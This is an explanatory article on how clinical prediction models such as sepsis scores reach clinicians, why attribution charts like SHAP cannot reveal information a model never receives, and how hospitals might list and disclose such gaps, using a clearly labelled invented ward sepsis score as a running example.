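# Telling clinicians what a prediction model cannot know and how it might fail

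## How clinical prediction models reach the bedside

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as a heart attack, readmission or death on the ward. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 American hospitals and found that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict the course or risks of their inpatients.

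Sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the body's own organs, is a common target for prediction models. Early treatment improves survival, but the early signs are easy to mistake for those of other conditions. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a sepsis model. Its second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to company figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

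A clinical prediction model works only from what the patient's record holds. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 20 users of a sepsis alert. One of them, an emergency physician, said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". The explanation interface is the part of the screen that tells a clinician how the model made a prediction and how far to rely on it. This interface usually lists the inputs the model used, but seldom covers what the model lacked, how it tends to go wrong, or where to be careful with it. A disclosure is a statement to the user about any of these last three things.

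### From past records to a probability

Developers build a model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. They pick the outcome and the predictors (the facts that will go in), and software then adjusts the model until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, the traditional method, each predictor gets a weight:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

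Here the x's are the patient's values (age, pulse, white cell count), the b's are the fitted weights, and the formula converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used this kind of formula. The second version adds together many small decision trees, so the effect of one measurement can depend on another. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it for the Mass General Brigham hospitals on about 250,000 past encounters. Its inputs were age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier use of care.

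A model can fit its training records very well and still predict badly for new patients because it has reproduced chance patterns in those records. The remedy for this problem, called overfitting, is to test the model on patients whose records weren't used to build it, preferably at another hospital. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) also advises developers to specify the patients, outcome, setting, users and decision before they touch any data.

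These choices stay in the finished product. A model's "risk of sepsis", for example, is the risk of meeting whichever definition of sepsis its developer chose. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and counted 5,832 cases by one, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by the third.

### Scores, alerts and lists of reasons

Clinicians often don't see the predicted probability. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* (2026) describes a tool that puts a red or yellow icon beside the patient's name on the ward overview, and no icon beside patients at low risk. Two hospitals in Brisbane use a points score that runs from 0 to 8 and above. Epic's sepsis model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score looks like a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 at Mass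 General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk.

The best form for a prediction seems to depend on the reader. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses and doctors at the Brisbane hospitals for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*. The doctors found the points arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a definite event. The nurses, who receive the alerts and have to pass them on, cared more about what to do at each score.

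*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how predictions reach nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, software extracts each patient's data and passes them to COMPOSER, a neural network that scores the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. The software then writes the score and the top reasons for it into the patient's record. Such reasons usually come from feature attribution, which divides a prediction into contributions from the model's inputs. If the score is above a set level, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspicion of infection, that tests or treatment are already under way, or that a doctor will be notified immediately. Answering silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours.

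The alert threshold is the predicted risk above which the software prompts the clinician to act. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this threshold has to come from medical reasoning, because it sets how many false alarms are worth accepting for each true one. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery at a 10% risk accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries disagreed about the right threshold, proposing figures from 5% to 40%.

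### The ward sepsis score

The running example is an invented model, the ward sepsis score. It uses age, vital signs and blood tests to predict the risk that an adult patient on a general ward will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, and it sends an alert when that risk reaches 15%. Suppose a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients and counts each patient once. The figures in the table are also invented.

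| Ward sepsis score (invented figures) | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score flags the patient | 33 | 100 | 133 |
| Score does not flag the patient | 17 | 850 | 867 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Here, it flags 33 of the 50 patients who develop sepsis, or 66%, and misses the other 17. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, which here is 33 of 133, or about 25%. The other 100 alerts are false alarms, roughly three for every true one. About 2% of the 867 patients without a flag still develop sepsis, compared with 5% of all patients on the ward.

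By the reasoning of Van Calster and colleagues, a ward that alerts at a predicted risk of 15% has accepted up to 85 false alarms for every 15 true ones, or nearly six to one. The score's overall ratio is lower, at three to one, because most flagged patients have a predicted risk well above 15%. If a ward finds three false alarms for every true one intolerable, its threshold is too low.

In evaluations of two sepsis models, most flagged patients did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's second sepsis model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In earlier work by its developers, COMPOSER had a positive predictive value of 20.1% with its threshold set for 80% sensitivity.

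These percentages depend heavily on whether one counts patients or predictions, because a model that recalculates every 15 minutes can flag the same patient dozens of times. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported that the Epic model's positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to respond to or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The invented 25% is a per-patient figure, so a nurse who answered every repeat alert would find that a much smaller share were correct.

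### Ranking and calibration

Sensitivity and positive predictive value describe a model at one threshold. Developers more often advertise the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. The 1,000 ward patients form 47,500 such pairs (50 with sepsis × 950 without). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

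Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the outcome. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues show this by imagining every ADNEX probability divided by 100. The ranking, and so the AUC, would stay the same, but clinicians who followed the model would advise against extensive surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. Dividing the ward sepsis score by 100 would leave every patient at 1% or less, so it would never trigger an alert.

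A higher AUC does not guarantee more trustworthy alerts. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the Epic model had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, but 20% of flagged patients had sepsis in Cleveland and 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was about three times as common in Oregon, and when a disease is more common, a smaller share of alerts are false. The positive predictive value on the ward is therefore more useful than the AUC to a clinician deciding whether to believe an alert.

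### How people respond to alerts

A hundred false alarms for 33 true ones can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) described losing trust in alerts and overriding most of them, including the appropriate ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for medication warnings can exceed 90%. The number of alerts each person receives probably matters as much as the share that are false. In San Diego, nurses received an average of 1.65 COMPOSER alerts each per month and closed only about 6% without answering, although the model's expected positive predictive value was no higher than the invented score's.

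Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer without enough checking, either by following its suggestions or by missing what it did not flag. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Because the experiment used a simulated system and many planted errors, it doesn't measure how often automation bias occurs in practice, but it does show that experience protects readers only partly.

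A missing alert or a low score can also mislead clinicians. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating either one as active reassurance. Experienced nurses in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues about staff who suspected that a patient was getting worse but did nothing because the score had not reached the level that required a response. On the invented ward, this habit puts the 17 patients whom the score misses at risk.

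### What a user may need to be told

A general warning that the model makes mistakes does little against alert fatigue or automation bias, because it applies equally to every alert and every absence of one. Clinicians need appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. For that, they need specific information about the model's inputs, its past failures, and the patient in front of them.

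Unrecorded variables are facts that bear on the outcome but that the model has no input for. The Brisbane score, for example, uses vital signs from a single moment. Clinicians there wanted it to include the patient's current conditions, medicines and earlier observations. Without these, a low oxygen level that is normal for someone with chronic lung disease looks like a new emergency. The ward sepsis score also receives no list of medicines. A disclosure about unrecorded variables applies to every patient and needs to change only when the model changes.

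A user may also need to know how and where the model fails. A failure mode is a describable way of going wrong, with a cause and a direction. For instance, beta blockers slow the heart, so an infected patient who takes them may keep a normal pulse, and the ward sepsis score may then underestimate the patient's risk. A caution setting is a group of patients, a place, a time or a use in which the model is known to do worse or has not been tested. At Mass General Brigham, the Epic model ranked patients less well on the wards (an AUC of 0.82) than in the emergency departments (0.90), and worse again in intensive care (0.76). Someone has to measure such differences, because users cannot infer them from a list of the model's inputs.

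Clinicians can also be told what is missing or unusual in the current patient's data. A missing input is a variable that the model normally uses but does not have, such as the result of a blood test still in the laboratory. *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage* (2025) presents a screen for ambulance crews with a separate panel for missing predictors. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which is designed to label a case "indeterminate" when the data look erroneous or too unlike those of the training patients. Only software can supply this information in time, because it changes with each patient and sometimes each hour.

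### Who writes disclosures and who reads them

The developer knows what went into the model and which patients it was built on. The hospital can find out how the model performs on its own wards. The clinical lead, the senior doctor or nurse responsible for its use in a service, knows what staff do when an alert appears. Often no single body has all this information. Among the hospitals with predictive AI in the survey by Richwine and colleagues, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% from other companies and 55% from their own staff. Some hospitals had models from more than one source, so a hospital may have to obtain disclosures for some models and write them from scratch for others.

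Readers also need different things from information about a model. A buyer comparing products wants to know what population each model was trained on and how it performed in outside tests. Model labels, which are short standard documents on a model's purpose, performance and limits, are meant to supply this. A safety committee must decide where to switch the model on and when to switch it off, and its members may weigh errors differently from the staff. In the qualitative study of hospital alerts, the people who governed the alerts most feared missed ones, while bedside clinicians complained of false ones. Bedside clinicians have the least time, and users of the sepsis alert that Henry and colleagues studied rarely managed to explore its more advanced features, such as the importance of each input.

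A warning about a model's limits may have to reach the clinicians who use it as well as the hospital that buys it. The developer of the Epic sepsis model advised hospitals that scores in the first hour of care are unreliable until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a count, who made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A buyer can read the advice in the developer's documents, and a safety committee can respond by speeding up blood tests. A nurse whose patient arrived forty minutes ago needs the screen to show that there is no reliable score yet because the blood count is not back.

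## Why explaining a prediction does not reveal what is missing

The reasons listed beside a score usually come from feature attribution, which works only with the model's inputs. A fact the model never received therefore cannot be among them. The list can still look complete because the inputs' contributions add up to the prediction.

### How the contributions add up

A common method for tabular records is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from a baseline, the average prediction for a reference group of patients, and gives every input a positive or negative contribution:

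prediction = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

SHAP calculates each input's contribution by entering the patient's values one at a time and recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. The order matters when inputs interact. For instance, a raised white cell count may add more to the predicted risk when it is entered after a fast breathing rate. SHAP therefore averages each input's effect over every possible order.

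In an invented example, a patient on the ward has fast breathing, a raised white cell count and a normal heart rate. The baseline is 5%, the average risk on the ward. The normal heart rate lowers the predicted risk by two percentage points wherever it comes in the order, so only the order of the other two inputs matters.

| Ward sepsis score (invented figures, in percentage points) | Breathing rate before white cells | White cells before breathing rate | Average contribution |
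|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Raised white cell count | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Normal heart rate | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Prediction (5% baseline plus contributions) | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The nurse sees only the last column, usually as a bar chart. At 9%, the patient is below the 15% alert threshold, so no alert appears.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among its inputs has three desirable properties: the contributions add up exactly to the prediction, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model gives that input more effect. Because the sum is exact, the chart has no remainder that might prompt a nurse to ask what else affects the patient's risk. But the sum matches the model's output regardless of the patient's actual risk, so the bars would still add up to 9% if the true risk were 30%.

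Even a missing input can be hard to spot on such a chart. For a simple weighted sum of unrelated inputs, each contribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If the software fills in a missing white cell count with the average, the contribution is zero, just as it would be for a patient whose measured count is average. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes a model of deaths in children's intensive care with 422 features. Each feature had a separate category for missing values, so an unmeasured value could have its own contribution. Neither approach creates a bar for a variable that is not an input to the model.

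### A normal heart rate on a beta blocker

Suppose the invented patient also takes a beta blocker. The ward sepsis score's inputs don't include medicines, so the chart still shows a bar of −2 for the normal heart rate. The bar correctly shows that a normal heart rate lowers the score. But the drug may be keeping this patient's heart rate normal, in which case a normal rate is poor evidence against infection.

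*The association between premorbid beta blocker exposure and mortality in sepsis* (Tan, Harazim and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine studies of sepsis patients, some of whom already took beta blockers. In one French study of 260 patients, those on beta blockers had an average heart rate of 100 beats a minute, against 109 for the others, although the two groups had similar organ failure scores. An average of 100 is still fast, so the drug probably hides the warning sign of a fast pulse in some patients and only makes it less obvious in others. Some of the studies found lower death rates among people who took beta blockers, so taking them is not a danger sign in itself. It does make the pulse harder to interpret.

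Deleting the heart rate bar would raise the total to 11%, but that figure would be no more trustworthy. The true risk depends on how often sepsis develops in patients who take the drug and have these other signs, and the chart cannot show that.

The sign of the bar also depends on the developer's choice of reference group, which the nurse never sees. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution rests on assumptions, including this choice. Suppose each extra beat per minute adds 0.2 percentage points to the ward score, the average pulse on the ward is 85, and the patient's is 75. The pulse then contributes 0.2 × (75 − 85), or −2 points. If the developer instead compares the patient with people on beta blockers, whose average pulse is 70, the contribution becomes +1. The bar changes from reassuring to worrying, although the patient and the model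 are the same. If the groups are otherwise alike, the baseline falls from 5% to 2% and the prediction is still 9%.

Developers must also decide how to represent inputs that the software has yet to enter. They can use values from the whole reference group, or only from patients who resemble this one on the inputs already entered. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which vital signs rarely are. Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between rankings of the inputs was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

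### Describing a model and explaining a patient

A doctor who asks why a patient is at risk usually wants to know the causes, because treatment works by changing causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that attributions cannot identify those causes. A prediction model learns which facts go together in its training records, and an attribution describes those associations.

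Researchers demonstrated this on simulated patients, for whom they had set the causes. Diabetes caused kidney disease and led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. The researchers then trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, leaving diabetes out of the data. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new patients, but insulin had the strongest association with its predictions. A reader who took a chart of these associations as medical advice might stop the insulin. Stopping it would not help the kidneys and would probably make the patient worse.

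Two other inputs were also misleading. Smoking caused kidney disease in the simulation, but it ranked last because it acted through high blood pressure, which the model already had as an input. Older age raised the risk of kidney disease in the simulated population but lowered the model's predicted risk, because the training data contained only hospital patients, and older people are often in hospital for other reasons.

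An attribution chart can show the effect of an unrecorded variable as the effect of a recorded one. In the insulin result, the effect of diabetes appeared as an effect of insulin, much as the effect of the beta blocker appears under heart rate on the ward. Neither the chart nor the model's good overall performance revealed this. Carriero and colleagues could identify the missing variable only because they had designed the simulation.

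### The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues

Clinicians know things that the model does not, so they might notice when its reasons are poor and discount the prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for an online survey. Each participant read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case.

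The Hospitalist reports that clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to establish their usual accuracy, six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to the summary by AHRQ PSNet (2024), a US government patient-safety site, three cases in each series had predictions from deliberately biased models. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

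The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The explanation was a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Without AI, clinicians made the right judgement about 73% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that level.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
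|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A biased model hurt clinicians' diagnostic performance much more than a standard model improved it, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients did not have.

The researchers had made the faults easy to see. In the biased cases, the heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote her as explaining that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies. To do that, the clinician must see that the highlighted area is bone, realise that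 bone density is standing in for age, conclude that the prediction is unsound, and set it aside.

The study is a limited guide to ward practice because it was a web survey, the participants were younger than average, and the researchers had planted gross biases. The problem in the beta blocker case is also harder to spot. Anyone who understands the picture can see that a highlighted bone is wrong, but a normal heart rate lowering the predicted risk of sepsis looks like sound medicine.

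*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue that checking a model's outputs is a more reliable safeguard than explaining them. The fall was larger without explanations, so the experiment shows that the heatmaps gave little protection, not that they caused the fall.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later evidence is mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice to clinicians. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered trust in it. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work.

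Two imaging experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

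Other favourable results are harder to attribute to the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer treatment would control the disease. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's prediction and a SHAP chart together, so the prediction alone might have caused the improvement.

A rise in average accuracy can also come entirely from cases in which the AI is right. If explanations make people more willing to follow any advice, good or bad, they will raise average accuracy whenever most of the advice is good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separated cases with right advice from cases with wrong advice. Written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations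 and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small non-clinical study with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found that participants who had seen a wrong AI answer were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they read the explanation.

In the best counterexample, Julian Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) quote the study's finding that experts with explanations were more likely both to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) say in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* that the study found people with explanations overruled wrong output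 less often, but the sentence Hatherley and colleagues quote contradicts this.

Explanations may work unusually well in radiology because the radiologist has the same image as the model and can check whether there is a lesion at the highlighted spot. A nurse who checks a bar chart explaining a prediction against the patient's record can confirm that the pulse is 75, but cannot learn from the chart that the model has no information about medicines.

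### The dispute over post hoc explanation

SHAP charts and heatmaps are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model too complex to read directly. Hatherley and colleagues summarise criticisms of these explanations before replying to them. Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a fully faithful one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold" and say they offer rationalisations instead of understanding. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

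Using a simpler model that people can read directly would remove the approximation, but it would not help the patient on the beta blocker. In the invented case, the −2 already describes exactly how the score treats a heart rate of 75. Carriero and colleagues make the same point about causes, noting that a transparent model still learns associations from whichever variables its developers recorded. A short, readable model does make it easier for a clinician to go through the inputs and think of what is missing.

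Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without matching the model's internal workings. Doctors often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, yet other clinicians rely on those explanations. An explanation can also help users understand how a model behaves. In an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

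Attributions are also good at exposing wrong or odd inputs. If someone on the invented ward types a breathing rate of 81 instead of 18, a very long bar for breathing will expose the mistake. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a real example from a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Inspecting the model revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, so the model might go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. In both examples the problem involves an input the model received, which an attribution method can highlight.

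However, an odd bar does not always indicate a fault. In the kidney simulation, the reversed effect of age accurately described hospital patients and helped the model to predict. A clinician would have been mistaken to reject the prediction because the bar pointed in an unexpected direction.

Clinicians seem to like attribution charts. Haas and colleagues showed three types of explanation to 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who mostly preferred SHAP for its clear graphics. The nurses and doctors in Barda and colleagues' focus groups found charts based on the same principle useful for assessing predictions. Neither study measured whether the charts helped anyone catch an error, and a clear chart may be more convincing even when it leaves something out.

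Both sides accept other information beside the chart. Barda and colleagues' design framework allows for relevant data that the model did not use. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post hoc explanations with facts about the system's training data, reliability, weaknesses and known difficult cases, so their defence of attribution relies partly on disclosing those facts.

### Explanation by chat

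A chat interface lets a clinician ask about a prediction in ordinary words. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared one with a conventional dashboard in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, which they released in October. Both interfaces used the same decision tree, a small model that predicts heart disease from 13 facts about a patient. Both offered the same tools: SHAP, what-if calculations and a search for changes that would reverse the prediction. In the chat version, a language model chose which tool to run, and fixed templates displayed the result. The language model made no predictions and never received the tools' output.

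When the researchers asked the five participants to describe the predictive model, one named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The predictive model is a decision tree whose inputs include the highest heart rate a patient reached, which beta blockers can lower, but not the patient's medicines. Because the language model can discuss beta blockers at length, a user who confuses the two models may assume that the prediction takes the drug into account.

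The chat did have advantages. Using it, four of the five participants correctly named the input that contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, whereas with the dashboard all five named the input that mattered most across patients. Participants found the chat clearer and easier to use, although they trusted the two interfaces about equally. The researchers had recruited ten people but excluded half for suspected AI-written answers or other misconduct, so the study shows that the confusion can happen but not how common it is.

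Another participant noticed a gap that neither interface showed. The model uses the number of major heart vessels visible on fluoroscopy, a type of moving X-ray, but general practitioners in Estonia do not have that result. The participant needed to know local practice to spot the problem, and no calculation on the model could have supplied that knowledge.

A chat assistant may also fail to tell a clinician whether the prediction model accounted for a medicine. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 25 requests that the available tools could not meet. The one they later used with participants handled 64% correctly, and the best handled 92%. Some of the language models responded to questions about treatment by running a series of patient-level explanations. If a clinician asked about beta blockers and received these explanations, the figures would be accurate but would not answer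 the question.

Supporting material can also make a chatbot's wrong answers more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) followed 46 physicians who answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Physicians who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. The answers with citations were not the same as those without, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap. The language model was also giving its own advice, whereas the heart disease assistant explained another model's prediction. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an explanation by how well supported it looks.

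A chat assistant could answer the beta blocker question if someone had given it a written statement that the ward sepsis score has no input for medicines and that a normal pulse may therefore be misleading. An attribution tool cannot produce that statement because the model contains no information about medicines.

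## Listing the information the model never receives

People have to write the statement of what a score lacks. The hospital that runs the ward sepsis score could draw up a list in four steps:

1. Get the exact inputs from the developer, including how staff record each one and how the software codes it.
2. Ask the clinicians who use the score what else bears on a patient's risk, and strike out anything that is already an input.
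3. Check the answers against real cases in which the score was wrong or clinicians departed from it.
4. Estimate how often each remaining fact occurs and whether it would change what staff do, and keep the few that matter most.

The list leaves out inputs that are missing for only one patient, such as a late blood result, because they need a different remedy.

### A score as an average

A predicted risk is an average over everything the model does not receive. If x stands for the recorded inputs and u for an unrecorded variable, then

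P(outcome | x) = Σᵤ P(outcome | x, u) × P(u | x)

The left side is the risk among all patients with the same inputs. The right side divides those patients into groups by u and weights each group's risk by its share of the patients.

Take the invented patient with fast breathing, a raised white cell count, a normal pulse and a score of 9%. Suppose that 10% of patients with these inputs take a beta blocker and have an 18% risk of sepsis, while the other 90% have a risk of 8% (all invented figures):

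(0.10 × 18%) + (0.90 × 8%) = 1.8% + 7.2% = 9%

Among 1,000 such patients, 18 of the 100 on beta blockers develop sepsis, as do 72 of the other 900. The total is 90, as predicted, so the model would pass a calibration check. But for the patients on beta blockers, whom any nurse could identify from the drug chart, the 9% score is half the true risk. Their true risk of 18% is above the 15% alert threshold, so they should have triggered an alert. For the other patients, whose true risk is 8%, the error hardly matters.

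The 18% applies to people who take beta blockers and also have fast breathing and a raised white cell count. It does not mean that beta blockers cause sepsis.

The weights in the formula can differ between hospitals. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues, 2026) studied 24,511 emergency patients with chest pain in Sweden, 30.1% of whom had beta blockers in their medication history. That share is probably well above the one on a general ward, but a heart ward might come close. If 30% of the invented patients took the drug and the two group risks stayed the same, the average risk would be 11%, and a score of 9% would be too low even on average. The Swedish model, which predicts heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, receives medication history. Developers can often add a missing input like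 this one, and until they do, the hospital can tell clinicians that the model lacks it.

### Facts that nobody writes down

Clinicians see a patient's colour and posture and hear the family say that something has changed. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* describes how clinicians use cues from the face and body to judge how ill someone is. This first impression is available immediately, as *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* notes, whereas some scores can't be calculated until blood test results are back.

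*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) compared physicians' impressions with four standard sepsis scores and a machine-learning model at one urban teaching hospital. Fifteen minutes after a critically ill patient arrived, the emergency physician rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The study included 59 physicians and 2,484 encounters, of which 275 (11%) ended with a discharge diagnosis of sepsis. The physicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the machine-learning model using the data available at that point and 0.66 or 0.67 for the standard scores. Using the data available at 60 minutes made no meaningful difference.

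The doctors may have done better because they had information that the scores lacked, or because they combined the same information more skilfully. The study may also slightly overstate their accuracy, because the outcome was a diagnosis, and a doctor who suspects sepsis in the first 15 minutes may make that diagnosis more likely to appear in the discharge papers. The study therefore gives a good reason to ask clinicians what they noticed, but it doesn't show what information to list as missing from the model.

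### Facts in the record that the model does not use

Home medicines and free-text notes are often in the record but not among the inputs. The developers of COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, tested adding information from the notes in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025). A language model searched the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, but only for patients whose scores were close to the alert threshold. On past patients, positive predictive value rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed (72.9% before, 72.1% after). In live use on 754 emergency encounters, positive predictive value was 58.2%, against 25.1% for the original model. The notes could not replace the other data, since a language model that looked for sepsis in the notes alone had a sensitivity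 of only 34.4%.

Clinical notes do not help with every prediction. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes a sepsis detection model in which 73% of the selected predictors came from notes. But Hixon, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models Does Not Improve Model Performance*, found no gain from notes when they predicted antibiotic resistance in patients with sepsis. A source that a model doesn't use may therefore contain useful information the model lacks, but someone has to show that it does.

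Detail can also disappear from a variable that the model does receive. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that 91% of 14,199 pneumonia patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. The zero meant that nobody had measured the pulse or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so a model trained on these records could not tell a pulse of 45 from one of 115. A list of input names would not reveal this, so the first step includes how each input is coded.

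### The patient's wishes

Models rarely receive information about what patients want, which affects what happens to them. In a second dataset, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They point out that some very elderly patients die at home, unexpectedly or by choice, and so are never readmitted. A low predicted risk of readmission can therefore mean either that a patient is likely to recover or that they are likely to die at home.

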